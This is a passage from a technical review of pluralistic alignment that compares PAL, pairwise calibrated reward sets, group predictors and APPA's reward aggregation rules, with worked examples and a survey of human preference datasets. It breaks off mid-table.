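This may reflect the dataset more than people's preferences. Its creators gave annotators strict instructions and kept only those whose answers matched the researchers' often enough, which removed much of the disagreement that PAL needs to discover different types of preference. The same paper describes a dataset of image preferences in which users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one user had rated.

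PAL's main practical advantage is that it needs little compute. The model in the earlier summary test had 594,000 trainable parameters and used embeddings from a language model with about 105 million parameters. A typical experiment took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card.

#### Pairwise calibration

PAL requires data on which choices came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* removes this requirement and uses only the share of annotators who preferred one response to another.

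The method trains several reward models and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank response A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, models with a combined weight of 0.7 should give it the higher reward. The calibration error is the average of

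(weight of the models that prefer A − share of annotators who prefer A)²

A small set can be accurate for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If one picks k annotators at random and, for each one, builds a reward model that reproduces that person's preferences, the share of these models that prefer A has a variance of at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the expected error is therefore no more than 0.01. The paper proves that a set within the permitted error always exists, with a size proportional to one divided by that error. No efficient method can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P equals NP.

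The researchers therefore use an approximation. They train one reward model on the annotators' shares, a second on the remaining errors, and so on, adjusting the weights each time. They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human judgments. Sets of only two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model that always selects one response outright.

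If 63% of annotators prefer A, a model that backs A outright has a squared error of 0.37², or about 0.14, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can predict 63% and have no error. The advantage of a calibrated set of reward models is that each can train its own policy, so the policies together reflect the disagreement instead of all favouring the majority's choice.

#### Why a component need not match a social group

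It is tempting to treat each reward model in a calibrated set as the voice of a group. The data cannot justify this, because very different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Consider two populations choosing among three responses:

| | Half the people rank them | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, people split evenly on every pair. Half of population 2 puts B first, but nobody in population 1 does. A calibrated set could match the data for population 1 perfectly and still include a reward model for people who put B first.

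The training procedure makes the reward models harder to interpret. Every model after the first learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it may not represent a consistent point of view.

PAL has more information because its training data shows which choices each person made, but its prototypes need not match social groups either. For example, a preference for short summaries could be equally common among the young and the old, or among Democrats and Republicans. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether a learned component stays the same when researchers resample the data, works on new questions, and predicts more than simple demographic descriptions do. They also recommend that people confirm any label researchers give it.

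### Comparing the methods

These studies use different tasks and measures, so their scores cannot show which method is most accurate. Yao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to use context examples, an idea they took from GPO. Its predictions were at distances of 0.134, 0.140 and 0.211 from the real shares in the three countries, all worse than GDPO's. But the fine-tuned Pythia was a full language model rather than GPO's small network, and GDPO had a separate model for each country.

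The choice of method depends mainly on what data a developer has. If a group has answered some survey questions, a group predictor can use those answers with little computation. If it has answered none, there is better evidence for using a model trained on SubPOP than for putting a group label in an ordinary prompt. If it isn't known in advance which divisions matter, a developer can use PAL or a calibrated set to look for them, but it may be unclear whose preferences the result represents.

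| Method | Data needed for a new group | Cost | Groups not in the training data | Whether one can check the output against real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group predictor (GPO) | Answer shares for about 15 questions | One small network, plus embeddings from a large model | Adapts from the group's answers without retraining | Yes, against the group's answers to other questions |
| Label in a prompt | None | No training; one model call per question | Accepts any label, but can move away from the group's real views | Yes, if members have answered or rated the same items |
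| Training on SubPOP | None, only a description | One round of fine-tuning for a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Improved almost as much as on training groups | Yes, against survey answers |
| Reward model per group (MaxMin-RLHF) | Enough comparisons to train a reward model | One large reward model per group, retrained several times | A new type of group needs a new model | Yes, against members' other choices, though the main tests used simulated users |
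| GDPO | Answer shares for many questions, with sample responses | One fine-tuned language model per group | Needs a new model | Yes for the opinion shares; members would have to judge the text |
| PAL | About 10 to 20 comparisons per person | A small network; a few new weights per person | Works if the new preferences are a mixture of existing prototypes | Yes for each person's choices, but not for a prototype as a social group |
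| Pairwise calibrated rewards | No group data, but several people must judge each pair | Several large reward models | Does not make predictions for named groups | Yes for the overall shares, but not for a single reward model |

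## From predicted probabilities to a training reward for several groups

A group predictor outputs a set of answer shares, but PPO needs a single number for each answer the policy gives. Srewa and colleagues described a method for converting the shares into that number in their December 2025 study, and *APPA* revised the method. Each group scores how well the policy's answer matches its predicted shares, and a central server then combines the groups' scores.

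### One training step

Before reinforcement learning begins, Srewa and colleagues fine-tune the policy to give the most common answer across all groups. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The server gives the policy a batch of survey questions. For each one, the policy writes out a probability for every option, such as "0.50,0.10,0.30,0.10". In a separate ranking task, it lists the options from most to least preferred.
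2. The server sends the questions and the policy's answers, together called a *rollout*, to every group.
3. Each group draws a few context examples from its own data. Its frozen predictor uses them to estimate the group's shares for each question, and these estimates are the targets.
4. Each group compares the policy's answers with its targets and returns one reward per answer.
5. The server combines the groups' rewards for each answer into one number, using an aggregation rule.
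6. PPO makes the answers with higher combined rewards more likely.

Between the last two steps, the server rescales the combined rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the rollout. An answer's reward therefore matters only relative to the others in the same rollout.

Each group keeps its survey data, but the server can still learn something from the rewards. It knows which reward each answer received, so it could work out a group's predicted shares if it collected the group's rewards for enough different answers to the same question.

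### Turning a match into a reward

*APPA* uses four rewards. The Wasserstein reward is the alignment score used for OpinionQA, and the JS reward is one minus the JS divergence. The other two are new. In their formulas, p is the policy's list of probabilities, t is a group's target, and K is the number of options:

Cosine reward = ½ × (1 + p · t / (|p| |t|))

Borda reward = Σ (K − k + 1) × match(k) / (K(K + 1)/2)

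The cosine reward measures how closely the two lists of shares point in the same direction. Because shares are never negative, this reward cannot fall below 0.5. The Borda reward compares rankings, and match(k) is 1 if the policy and the group have the same option in place k and 0 otherwise. With four options, matches in first, second, third and fourth place are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 10.

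Take the question about Germany's influence in the European Union and the invented Nigerian shares from earlier, 0.30 for "too much", 0.10 for "too little", 0.40 for "about the right amount" and 0.20 for "don't know". Suppose the policy's answer is 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and that in the ranking task it puts "too much" first and "about the right amount" second, with "don't know" third:

| Reward | Score |
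|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.83 |
| Cosine | 0.96 |
| JS | 0.96 |
| Borda | 0.30 |

The ranking swaps only the first two options, but it loses 7 of the 10 points because the Borda reward gives credit only for options in exactly the right place. If the policy moved the group's first choice to last place and kept the others in the right order, every option would be in the wrong place and the reward would be 0. A random ranking scores 1/K on average, or 0.25 with four options.

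The Wasserstein reward has a different problem with this question, because it treats the options as steps on a scale in the order they appear. This places "too much" closer to "too little" than to "about the right amount". Srewa and colleagues therefore use the JS reward for countries and keep the Wasserstein reward for the US groups. They had recommended the Wasserstein and cosine rewards for country data in the December 2025 study.

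Early on, the policy often wrote the wrong number of values or probabilities that did not sum to one. *APPA* therefore includes a format score between 0 and 1:

final reward = 0.85 × group reward + 0.15 × format score

In the probability task, the format score depends on whether the answer has K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In the ranking task, the format score is the fraction of the options that the policy lists validly and without repeats. The answer above, if correctly formatted, would get a final Wasserstein reward of 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 = 0.86. An answer that the server cannot read at all gets 0.

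#### Rewards written as distances

The December 2025 study also has a reward based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It defines both this and the Wasserstein reward as distances, so 0 is a perfect match and higher numbers are worse. Because PPO trains the policy to increase its reward, these formulas, applied literally, would train it to disagree with every group. But the policy's distance from the targets fell during training, so the code must reverse the sign somewhere.

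Whether distances are converted to rewards before or after aggregation affects the aggregation rules. Suppose two groups are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from the policy's answer. If the server takes the minimum of the distances, it selects 0.1, which belongs to the group that the policy serves better. If the groups first convert the distances to rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the minimum is 0.7, which belongs to the group that the policy serves worse. The paper describes the minimum rule as a way to leave no group behind, which fits the minimum of the rewards, but its formulas take the minimum of the distances. *APPA* removes the ambiguity by defining every reward so that higher is better.

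### Average, minimum and maximum

The simplest aggregation rule averages the groups' rewards, so a large gain for one group can offset a loss for another. The minimum rule uses only the lowest reward, so an answer scores higher only if it becomes better for the group it serves worst. The maximum rule uses only the highest reward, which encourages the policy to please whichever group is easiest to please.

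Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect all three with one formula:

combined reward = (1/α) × log((exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N)

Here r₁ to r_N are the groups' rewards, and α is a number that the developer chooses. At α = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, Park and colleagues define the result as the average. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches the minimum, and as α grows, it approaches the maximum. For three groups with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the results are:

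| α | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.60 |
| −10 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.76 |
| 0 (average) | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 0.90 |

Because these rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting α to −1 barely changes the average. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs a much more negative α.

Park and colleagues justify the formula with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions:

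- Monotonicity: raising one group's reward never lowers the combined reward.
- Symmetry: it does not matter which group is which.
- Continuity: a small change in rewards cannot cause a jump in the result.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: when comparing two answers, groups that are equally happy with both have no influence.
- Translation independence: adding the same amount to every reward does not change which answer is better.
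- The Pigou-Dalton principle: moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one does not make the result worse.

The last axiom holds only if α is zero or negative. With α at 10, two groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 have a combined reward of 0.83. If both groups had rewards of 0.7, the combined reward would be 0.7, so the more equal outcome would receive a lower reward.

The axioms narrow the choice to a family of rules but do not determine α, so the developer still has to decide how much a gain for a badly served group is worth compared with a gain for a well-served one. The formula also assumes that rewards are comparable across groups, so that 0.8 for Nigeria means the same as 0.8 for Japan. But if one country's opinions are evenly spread and another's are concentrated on a single option, a vague answer scores well for the first and badly for the second, even if people in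 both find it equally unhelpful.

### APPA's adaptive weights

In APPA's rule, the server chooses the weights during training according to how well the policy has recently served each group. For each group, it keeps a running score, h, which it updates after every rollout:

new h = 0.8 × old h + 0.2 × the group's average reward in this rollout

The score starts at 0. Each group's weight then depends on how low its score is:

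α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h)/0.1)

The sum covers all the groups, so the weights add up to one. The server puts them into this formula:

combined reward = log((exp(α₁r₁) + … + exp(α_N r_N)) / N)

Srewa and colleagues use these weights only when the groups' rewards differ enough. They measure this with the Fairness Index from *PluralLLM*, calculated from the groups' rewards on each question and averaged over the rollout, rather than from overall alignment scores. If the index is at least 0.99, the server takes a plain average instead.

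Suppose that three groups have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on every question, and that their running scores have settled at the same values. The average is 0.767 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the index is 1 / (1 + (0.125/0.767)²) = 0.974. This is below 0.99, so the adaptive rule applies, and the weights are as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward and running score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
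| exp((1 − h)/0.1) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Weight | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Share of influence on the update | 3% | 8% | 89% |

The last row shows how strongly the combined reward responds to a small change in each group's reward. These values differ slightly from the weights because each weight also appears inside an exponential.

The December 2025 study set the threshold for this index at 0.9. With the same rewards, the server would have used a plain average, giving each group a third of the influence. This threshold is loose, because one group can be a third worse off than another without triggering a correction.

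#### How the rule compares with a fixed α

Park and colleagues' formula also gives the weights 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 when α is fixed at −10, which corresponds to APPA's temperature of 0.1. This is because a small change in a group's reward r then changes the combined reward in proportion to exp(−10r). This fixed rule calculates the weights from the rewards for the current answer, while APPA calculates them from each group's history across many questions.

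This difference matters because the two approaches protect different things. Consider two groups, two questions and two possible policies:

| | Group A, question 1 | Group B, question 1 | Group A, question 2 | Group B, question 2 | Each group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The minimum rule favours policy 2, because its lowest reward on each question is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for policy 1. But policy 1 has a higher average reward for both groups over the two questions. It therefore also has a higher *worst-group score*, the lowest of the groups' averages, which Srewa and colleagues report as their main measure of protection. APPA would weight the two groups equally because their histories are equal, and so would favour policy 1. Tracking histories therefore makes sense if the aim is to raise the worst-group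 score.

The Fairness Index has the same flaw as the minimum rule. It is 0.92 for policy 1 and 1 for policy 2, so policy 2 scores as fairer even though it serves both groups worse.

The rest of APPA's formula adds little. Its exponential terms slightly favour groups with higher current rewards, so with equal weights, the best-served group would have slightly more influence than the others. A weighted average with the same weights would be simpler and avoid this.

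#### An incentive to complain

Under the adaptive rule, a group can gain weight by reporting low scores. If group 1 in the example always subtracted 0.4 from its real reward, its running score would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and its weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.71. Its reports would still rank the policy's answers in the order the group prefers. The server could not easily detect the subtraction, because the group's data are private.

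The groups in these experiments are simulated, so none of them can cheat. Park and colleagues study cheating by people who state their preferences as probabilities. They design a system that charges each person a cost that depends on their report, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. An organisation that used APPA with real, separate participants would need a similar system or a way to audit the rewards.

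### The December 2025 experiment

Srewa and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on the country data. They held out 20% of the data for testing. They tried six rewards in the probability task and three in the ranking task, each with the same four aggregation rules, for a total of 36 combinations.

The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average over countries, followed by the score of the worst-served country:

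| Reward used in training | Measured by | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Cosine | Wasserstein distance | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| KL | Wasserstein distance | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Borda (ranking task) | Borda score (higher is better) | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

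Before reinforcement learning, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.10, so training on the groups' rewards roughly halved it. The choice of rule made much less difference, since most gaps between rules are 0.01 or 0.02. The table of results has no error bars, so a second run might rank the rules differently.

The Wasserstein distances don't support Srewa and colleagues' conclusion that the adaptive rule improves the worst-group score compared with the average rule. With the cosine reward, the two rules also have the same Kendall correlation, another measure of how well rankings agree, both on average (0.28) and for the worst group (0.19).

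The likely reason is the threshold of 0.9. Before reinforcement learning began, the Fairness Index was already 0.98 for the Wasserstein reward and 0.97 for the cosine reward. If it stayed above 0.9 throughout training, the adaptive rule never took effect and the two rules were the same. With the KL reward, the index started at 0.88 and the two rules gave different results, with the average rule doing slightly better.

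The adaptive rule does best with the Borda reward, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.58 for the average rule. But the worst-served country, which the adaptive rule is meant to help, scored slightly lower under it, at 0.45 compared with 0.47 under the average rule. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but according to the table that is the average.

The maximum rule should be the least fair, but with the KL reward it had the lowest distance both on average and for the worst-served country. This would make sense if the server took the maximum of the distances, because training would then have focused on the worst-served group. But with the Wasserstein reward, the maximum rule had the worst result for the worst-served country, so the results do not show how the code handled the sign.

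### The APPA experiment

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99, dropped the maximum rule and tested more widely. They trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on the country data and the US groups, in both the probability and the ranking task. Each training run used one GPU. They tested the policies on held-out data, but only for the groups whose rewards were used in training.

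#### Probabilities

The table gives the average alignment score and the worst-group score, using the JS reward for countries and the Wasserstein reward for US groups:

| Groups | Policy | Before PPO | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries | Llama | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
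| Countries | Qwen | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US groups | Gemma | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups | Llama | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

The adaptive rule scored highest in every row. For Gemma and Llama, it raised the worst-group score by 2% to 4% over the average rule. Most of the improvement came from PPO itself. With Gemma, the worst-served US group gained 0.109 under the average rule, and the adaptive rule added another 0.019.

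The exception, which the table leaves out, is Qwen on the US groups, where the average score was 0.823 with the minimum rule and 0.780 with the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to respond to the adaptive weights.

The weights probably did not cause the improvement on country data, because they would have been nearly equal. Gemma's worst-served country finished only 0.018 below the average. If the running scores had the same gap, that country would get exp(0.018/0.1), or about 1.2 times the weight of an average country. Before PPO, the gap was even smaller. Such a small difference in weight could help the worst-served country a little, but it is not obvious why it would raise the average by 0.022. It also doesn't explain why the average rule left Qwen slightly worse than before PPO, while the adaptive rule raised its average by 0.094. Differences between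 training runs could explain part of this, and repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much.

The gaps were larger among the US groups. The worst-served group started 0.121 below the average for both Gemma and Llama, enough to give it about 3.4 times the weight of an average group.

A plot of individual groups shows Gemma scoring between 0.88 and 0.89 for eight countries under the adaptive rule. All eight are above the average for all countries, so they don't include the worst-served country, which scores 0.843.

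The baseline before PPO is also weak. It learned only the most popular answer to each question, but it is tested on whether it gives the right share for each answer. A stronger baseline would fine-tune the policy directly on the average of the predicted shares, without reinforcement learning. The researchers could easily do this because they have every group's predicted shares. Comparing PPO with this baseline would show how much PPO contributes when the groups do not need to keep their predictions private.

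#### What happened to fairness

On the country data, the Fairness Index for Gemma rose from 0.940 before PPO to 0.970 with the average rule and 0.999 with the other two. But the gap between the average country and the worst-served one also grew, from 0.007 before PPO to 0.027 with the average rule and 0.018 with the adaptive rule. The index and the gap can both rise because the index measures how equal the countries' rewards are on each question, while the gap compares their averages over all questions.

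On the country data, the average rule's index is between 0.0300 and 0.0302 lower than the minimum rule's in eight of the nine combinations of model and measure. Three different models would not normally produce such a constant gap, and the paper does not explain it. If every question were equally unfair, Gemma's figures would correspond to a standard deviation between countries of 0.15 under the average rule and about 0.02 under the adaptive rule, even though both rules have the same targets and similar average scores. Until someone explains these results, the alignment scores are better evidence about the rules than the index is.

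#### Rankings and the figure of 28%

The ranking results use the Borda score:

| Groups | Policy | Untrained | Before PPO | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
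| US groups | Gemma | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups | Llama | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups | Qwen | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The abstract of *APPA* reports that the adaptive rule improves worst-group alignment by up to 28% over the average rule. This figure comes from the first row, where the worst-served country scored 0.461 under the adaptive rule and 0.359 under the average rule, a ratio of 1.28.

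The comparison is accurate, but it makes the adaptive rule look more effective than it was. Before training, Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. The initial fine-tuning reduced this to 0.329, and PPO with the average rule recovered only a small part of the loss. The adaptive rule's worst-group score was only 6% higher than the untrained model's. Its advantage over the average rule was 17% and 22% in the other two country rows, and between 2% and 10% on the US groups.

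On the US groups, the minimum rule gave the worst-served group a higher score than the adaptive rule did for both Llama (0.294 compared with 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 compared with 0.230). The adaptive rule had higher averages for both models, so the choice between them depends on how much one values the worst-served group. With Gemma, the average rule had the highest average, 0.518. None of the three rules raised the worst-group score above its level before PPO for Gemma or Qwen.

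After PPO, the worst-served US groups scored between 0.210 and 0.315, while a random ranking of four options would average 0.25. The comparison is rough because the number of options varies between questions, but it suggests that the policies had learned very little about how those groups would rank them.

### The limit on one shared answer

The policy's prompt doesn't specify a group, so all the groups score the same answer. If they disagree, no rule for aggregating their scores can make that answer right for all of them.

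One can calculate how good a shared answer can be. Let D be the normalised distance between two groups' targets, where 0 means identical and 1 means as far apart as possible. Whatever answer p the policy gives, the triangle inequality requires that

distance(p, target 1) + distance(p, target 2) ≥ D

This is the rule that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. The two distances add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. If the reward is one minus the distance, then

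worst-group score on a question ≤ 1 − D/2

The two groups furthest apart set the tightest limit. The same argument applies to a whole test set if D is the average distance between two groups over all the questions.

The Wasserstein reward follows this formula exactly. In the earlier example, the normalised distance between groups A and B was 0.083, so the limit is 1 − 0.083/2 = 0.958. The pooled average reached this limit for both groups. With two groups, the pooled average is always halfway between them on this measure, so no shared answer can give the worse-off group a higher reward.

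The argument needs a small change for APPA's JS reward, because the square root of the JS divergence obeys the triangle inequality but the divergence does not. If D is the square root of the divergence between the two targets, at least one group's target must be at a distance of D/2 or more from the policy's answer, and its divergence from that answer must be at least D²/4. That group's reward can therefore be at most 1 − D²/4, which is one minus a quarter of the divergence between the two targets.

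The question about Germany, which appears in the sample prompts of both papers, shows what this means for real disagreement. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Germany don’t erase concerns about its influence within EU* (2017) reports that 10% of Germans thought their country had too much influence, 26% too little and 60% about the right amount, which leaves 4% for the last option. In five of the other nine EU countries surveyed, the prevailing view was that Germany had too much influence, most commonly in Greece, Spain and Italy. The second row of the table is an invented country with that view:

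| | Too much | Too little | About right | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Invented country | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.145 | 0.365 | 0.04 |

The JS divergence between the two countries is 0.417, so the limit on the worst-group score is 1 − 0.417/4 = 0.896. The average of the two countries' answer distributions comes close to this limit, earning rewards of 0.88 for Germany and 0.89 for the other country. But it describes both countries poorly. It predicts that 45% of Germans think their country is too powerful, when the real figure is 10%. It also predicts that "too much" is the most common answer in Germany, where six in ten people chose "about the right amount".

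This makes the country results harder to interpret. Gemma's best average score, 0.861, is lower than one shared answer could achieve for two countries that disagree as sharply as these, so a policy could reach that score while hiding large disagreements. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in the December 2025 study that Pew's questions may make it relatively easy to satisfy several groups at once, and suggest testing the method where preferences conflict more.

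The limit still applies when the groups' rewards are equal. Suppose everyone in one group chooses the first of four ordered options and everyone in another chooses the last. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two options scores 0.5 for both groups on the Wasserstein measure, so the Fairness Index is 1 even though the answer is badly wrong for everyone. If the policy described only the first group, that group would score 1, the other would score 0, and the index would fall to 0.5. Neither answer is useful to someone who wants to know what the second group thinks.

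The most direct solution is to name the group in the prompt, or to give the policy the same context examples as the predictor. Each group's predictor could then score only the answers for that group. The policy could give different answers for Germany and Greece, so it would no longer be limited to a single answer for people who disagree. An aggregation rule would still matter because the groups would share the limited capacity of one small model.

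That solution does not help when there can be only one output, such as a public statement or a default setting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personalised reward models that vote on several candidate responses. As people's values change, developers update the jury by fitting new weights for annotators instead of retraining the whole system. If the models vote by ranking the candidates, developers don't have to assume that a reward of 0.8 means the same for every group, but the groups that lose the vote still get a response they did not want.

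## Whether survey opinions show how groups rate model responses

The rewards used in work from GPO to APPA measure how closely a model reproduces a group's survey answers. Chatbot users judge replies on other qualities, such as whether they are useful, fair, clear and polite. Someone who opposes abortion may rate a reply that explains both sides higher than one that supports their view but lectures them.

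Zhao and colleagues connect the two by treating each survey option as a possible response. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B support a policy. On a scale from 1 to 5, everyone gives 4 to a reply that argues for their own side, 2 to a reply that argues for the other side, and 4.2 to a balanced reply. The average ratings are:

| Reply | Group A | Group B |
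|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Argues against the policy | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Balanced | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A predictor trained on the survey, in which the two groups disagree, would rank the two one-sided replies correctly for each group. But no survey option corresponds to the balanced reply, so the predictor would not learn that both groups like it best.

Two groups with the same opinion may still rate a reply differently because one has less patience with refusals or long lists.

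### When people can choose a balanced reply

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 participants in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations, and picked a favourite from four replies to each. One reply was balanced, two expressed opposite values, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default reply.

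Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts derived from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1, 0.5 or 0, with 0.5 for the balanced reply, and averaged each person's scores. Their main analysis excluded choices of the default reply.

In all five countries, people's averages were most often close to 0.5, though many people clearly leaned secular or traditional. This fits the idea that people often like balanced replies, but does not prove it, because someone who chose the secular reply half the time and the traditional reply the other half would also average 0.5. The share of people who chose the balanced reply to each prompt would be better evidence.

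### Ratings in live conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

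Before the conversations, participants filled in a survey on how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in a language model. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite reply did on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with the survey answers.

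Even a survey about chatbots was a poor guide to how people judged particular replies, and surveys about immigration or taxes are less closely related to those judgments. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. Some survey answers also varied too little between people to predict much. Nearly everyone considered factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100.

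Features that opinion surveys don't cover also affected the ratings. Longer replies, numbered lists and replies that ended with a question scored higher, while refusals scored lower. However, the features that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

The ranking of the models depended on where the raters lived. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of this variation is probably chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied considerably. People in different regions also brought up different subjects, and a model may be better at some subjects than at others. But subject matter cannot fully explain the differences between individuals,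 because people who asked practically the same question still disagreed about the replies.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a sample of participants choose one model for everyone. In the US data, the population as a whole tended to rate the models picked by a panel of 100 white people higher than those picked by a representative panel of 100, but non-white people tended to rate them lower. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random.

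#### Age matters more than politics

A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age divided people more than politics did. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through their employer, the research recruitment company Prolific. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

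On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second among the younger group and tenth among the older group.

These figures may overstate the differences in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models had such close scores that a tiny change could move them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the age difference may reflect what younger and older people ask about.

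The result is still relevant to group predictors, because the divisions that matter most in opinion polls may not matter most to chatbot users. The 22 US groups in GPO's experiments include liberals, conservatives, Democrats and Republicans, but no age groups.

### Ratings of the same replies

When every group rates the same replies, differences in subject matter cannot explain differences in the ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used this design to study safety in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 US raters each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 judgments per conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% were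 "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues mainly compare how consistently each racial or ethnic group rated, rather than the groups' average ratings. White raters were more likely than others to agree on the most popular answer, and multiracial raters were less likely. Each group had only 13 to 25 raters.

The sharpest reported division is between the raters and trained safety experts. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert considered the conversation unsafe but the majority considered it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A predictor given only demographic groups would miss this division.

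*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses these ratings together with a second set of 990 conversations, rated by people in India and the United States. It concludes that combinations of race, gender and age have a major effect on ratings, and that this effect depends on how harmful the conversation is. GPO's experiments did not include groups defined by more than one trait.

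#### How large the differences are

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much groups differ in their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five replies each to prompts related to gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were objectionable. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5 for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

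The table lists the significant differences, after allowing for participants' other characteristics:

| Group | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
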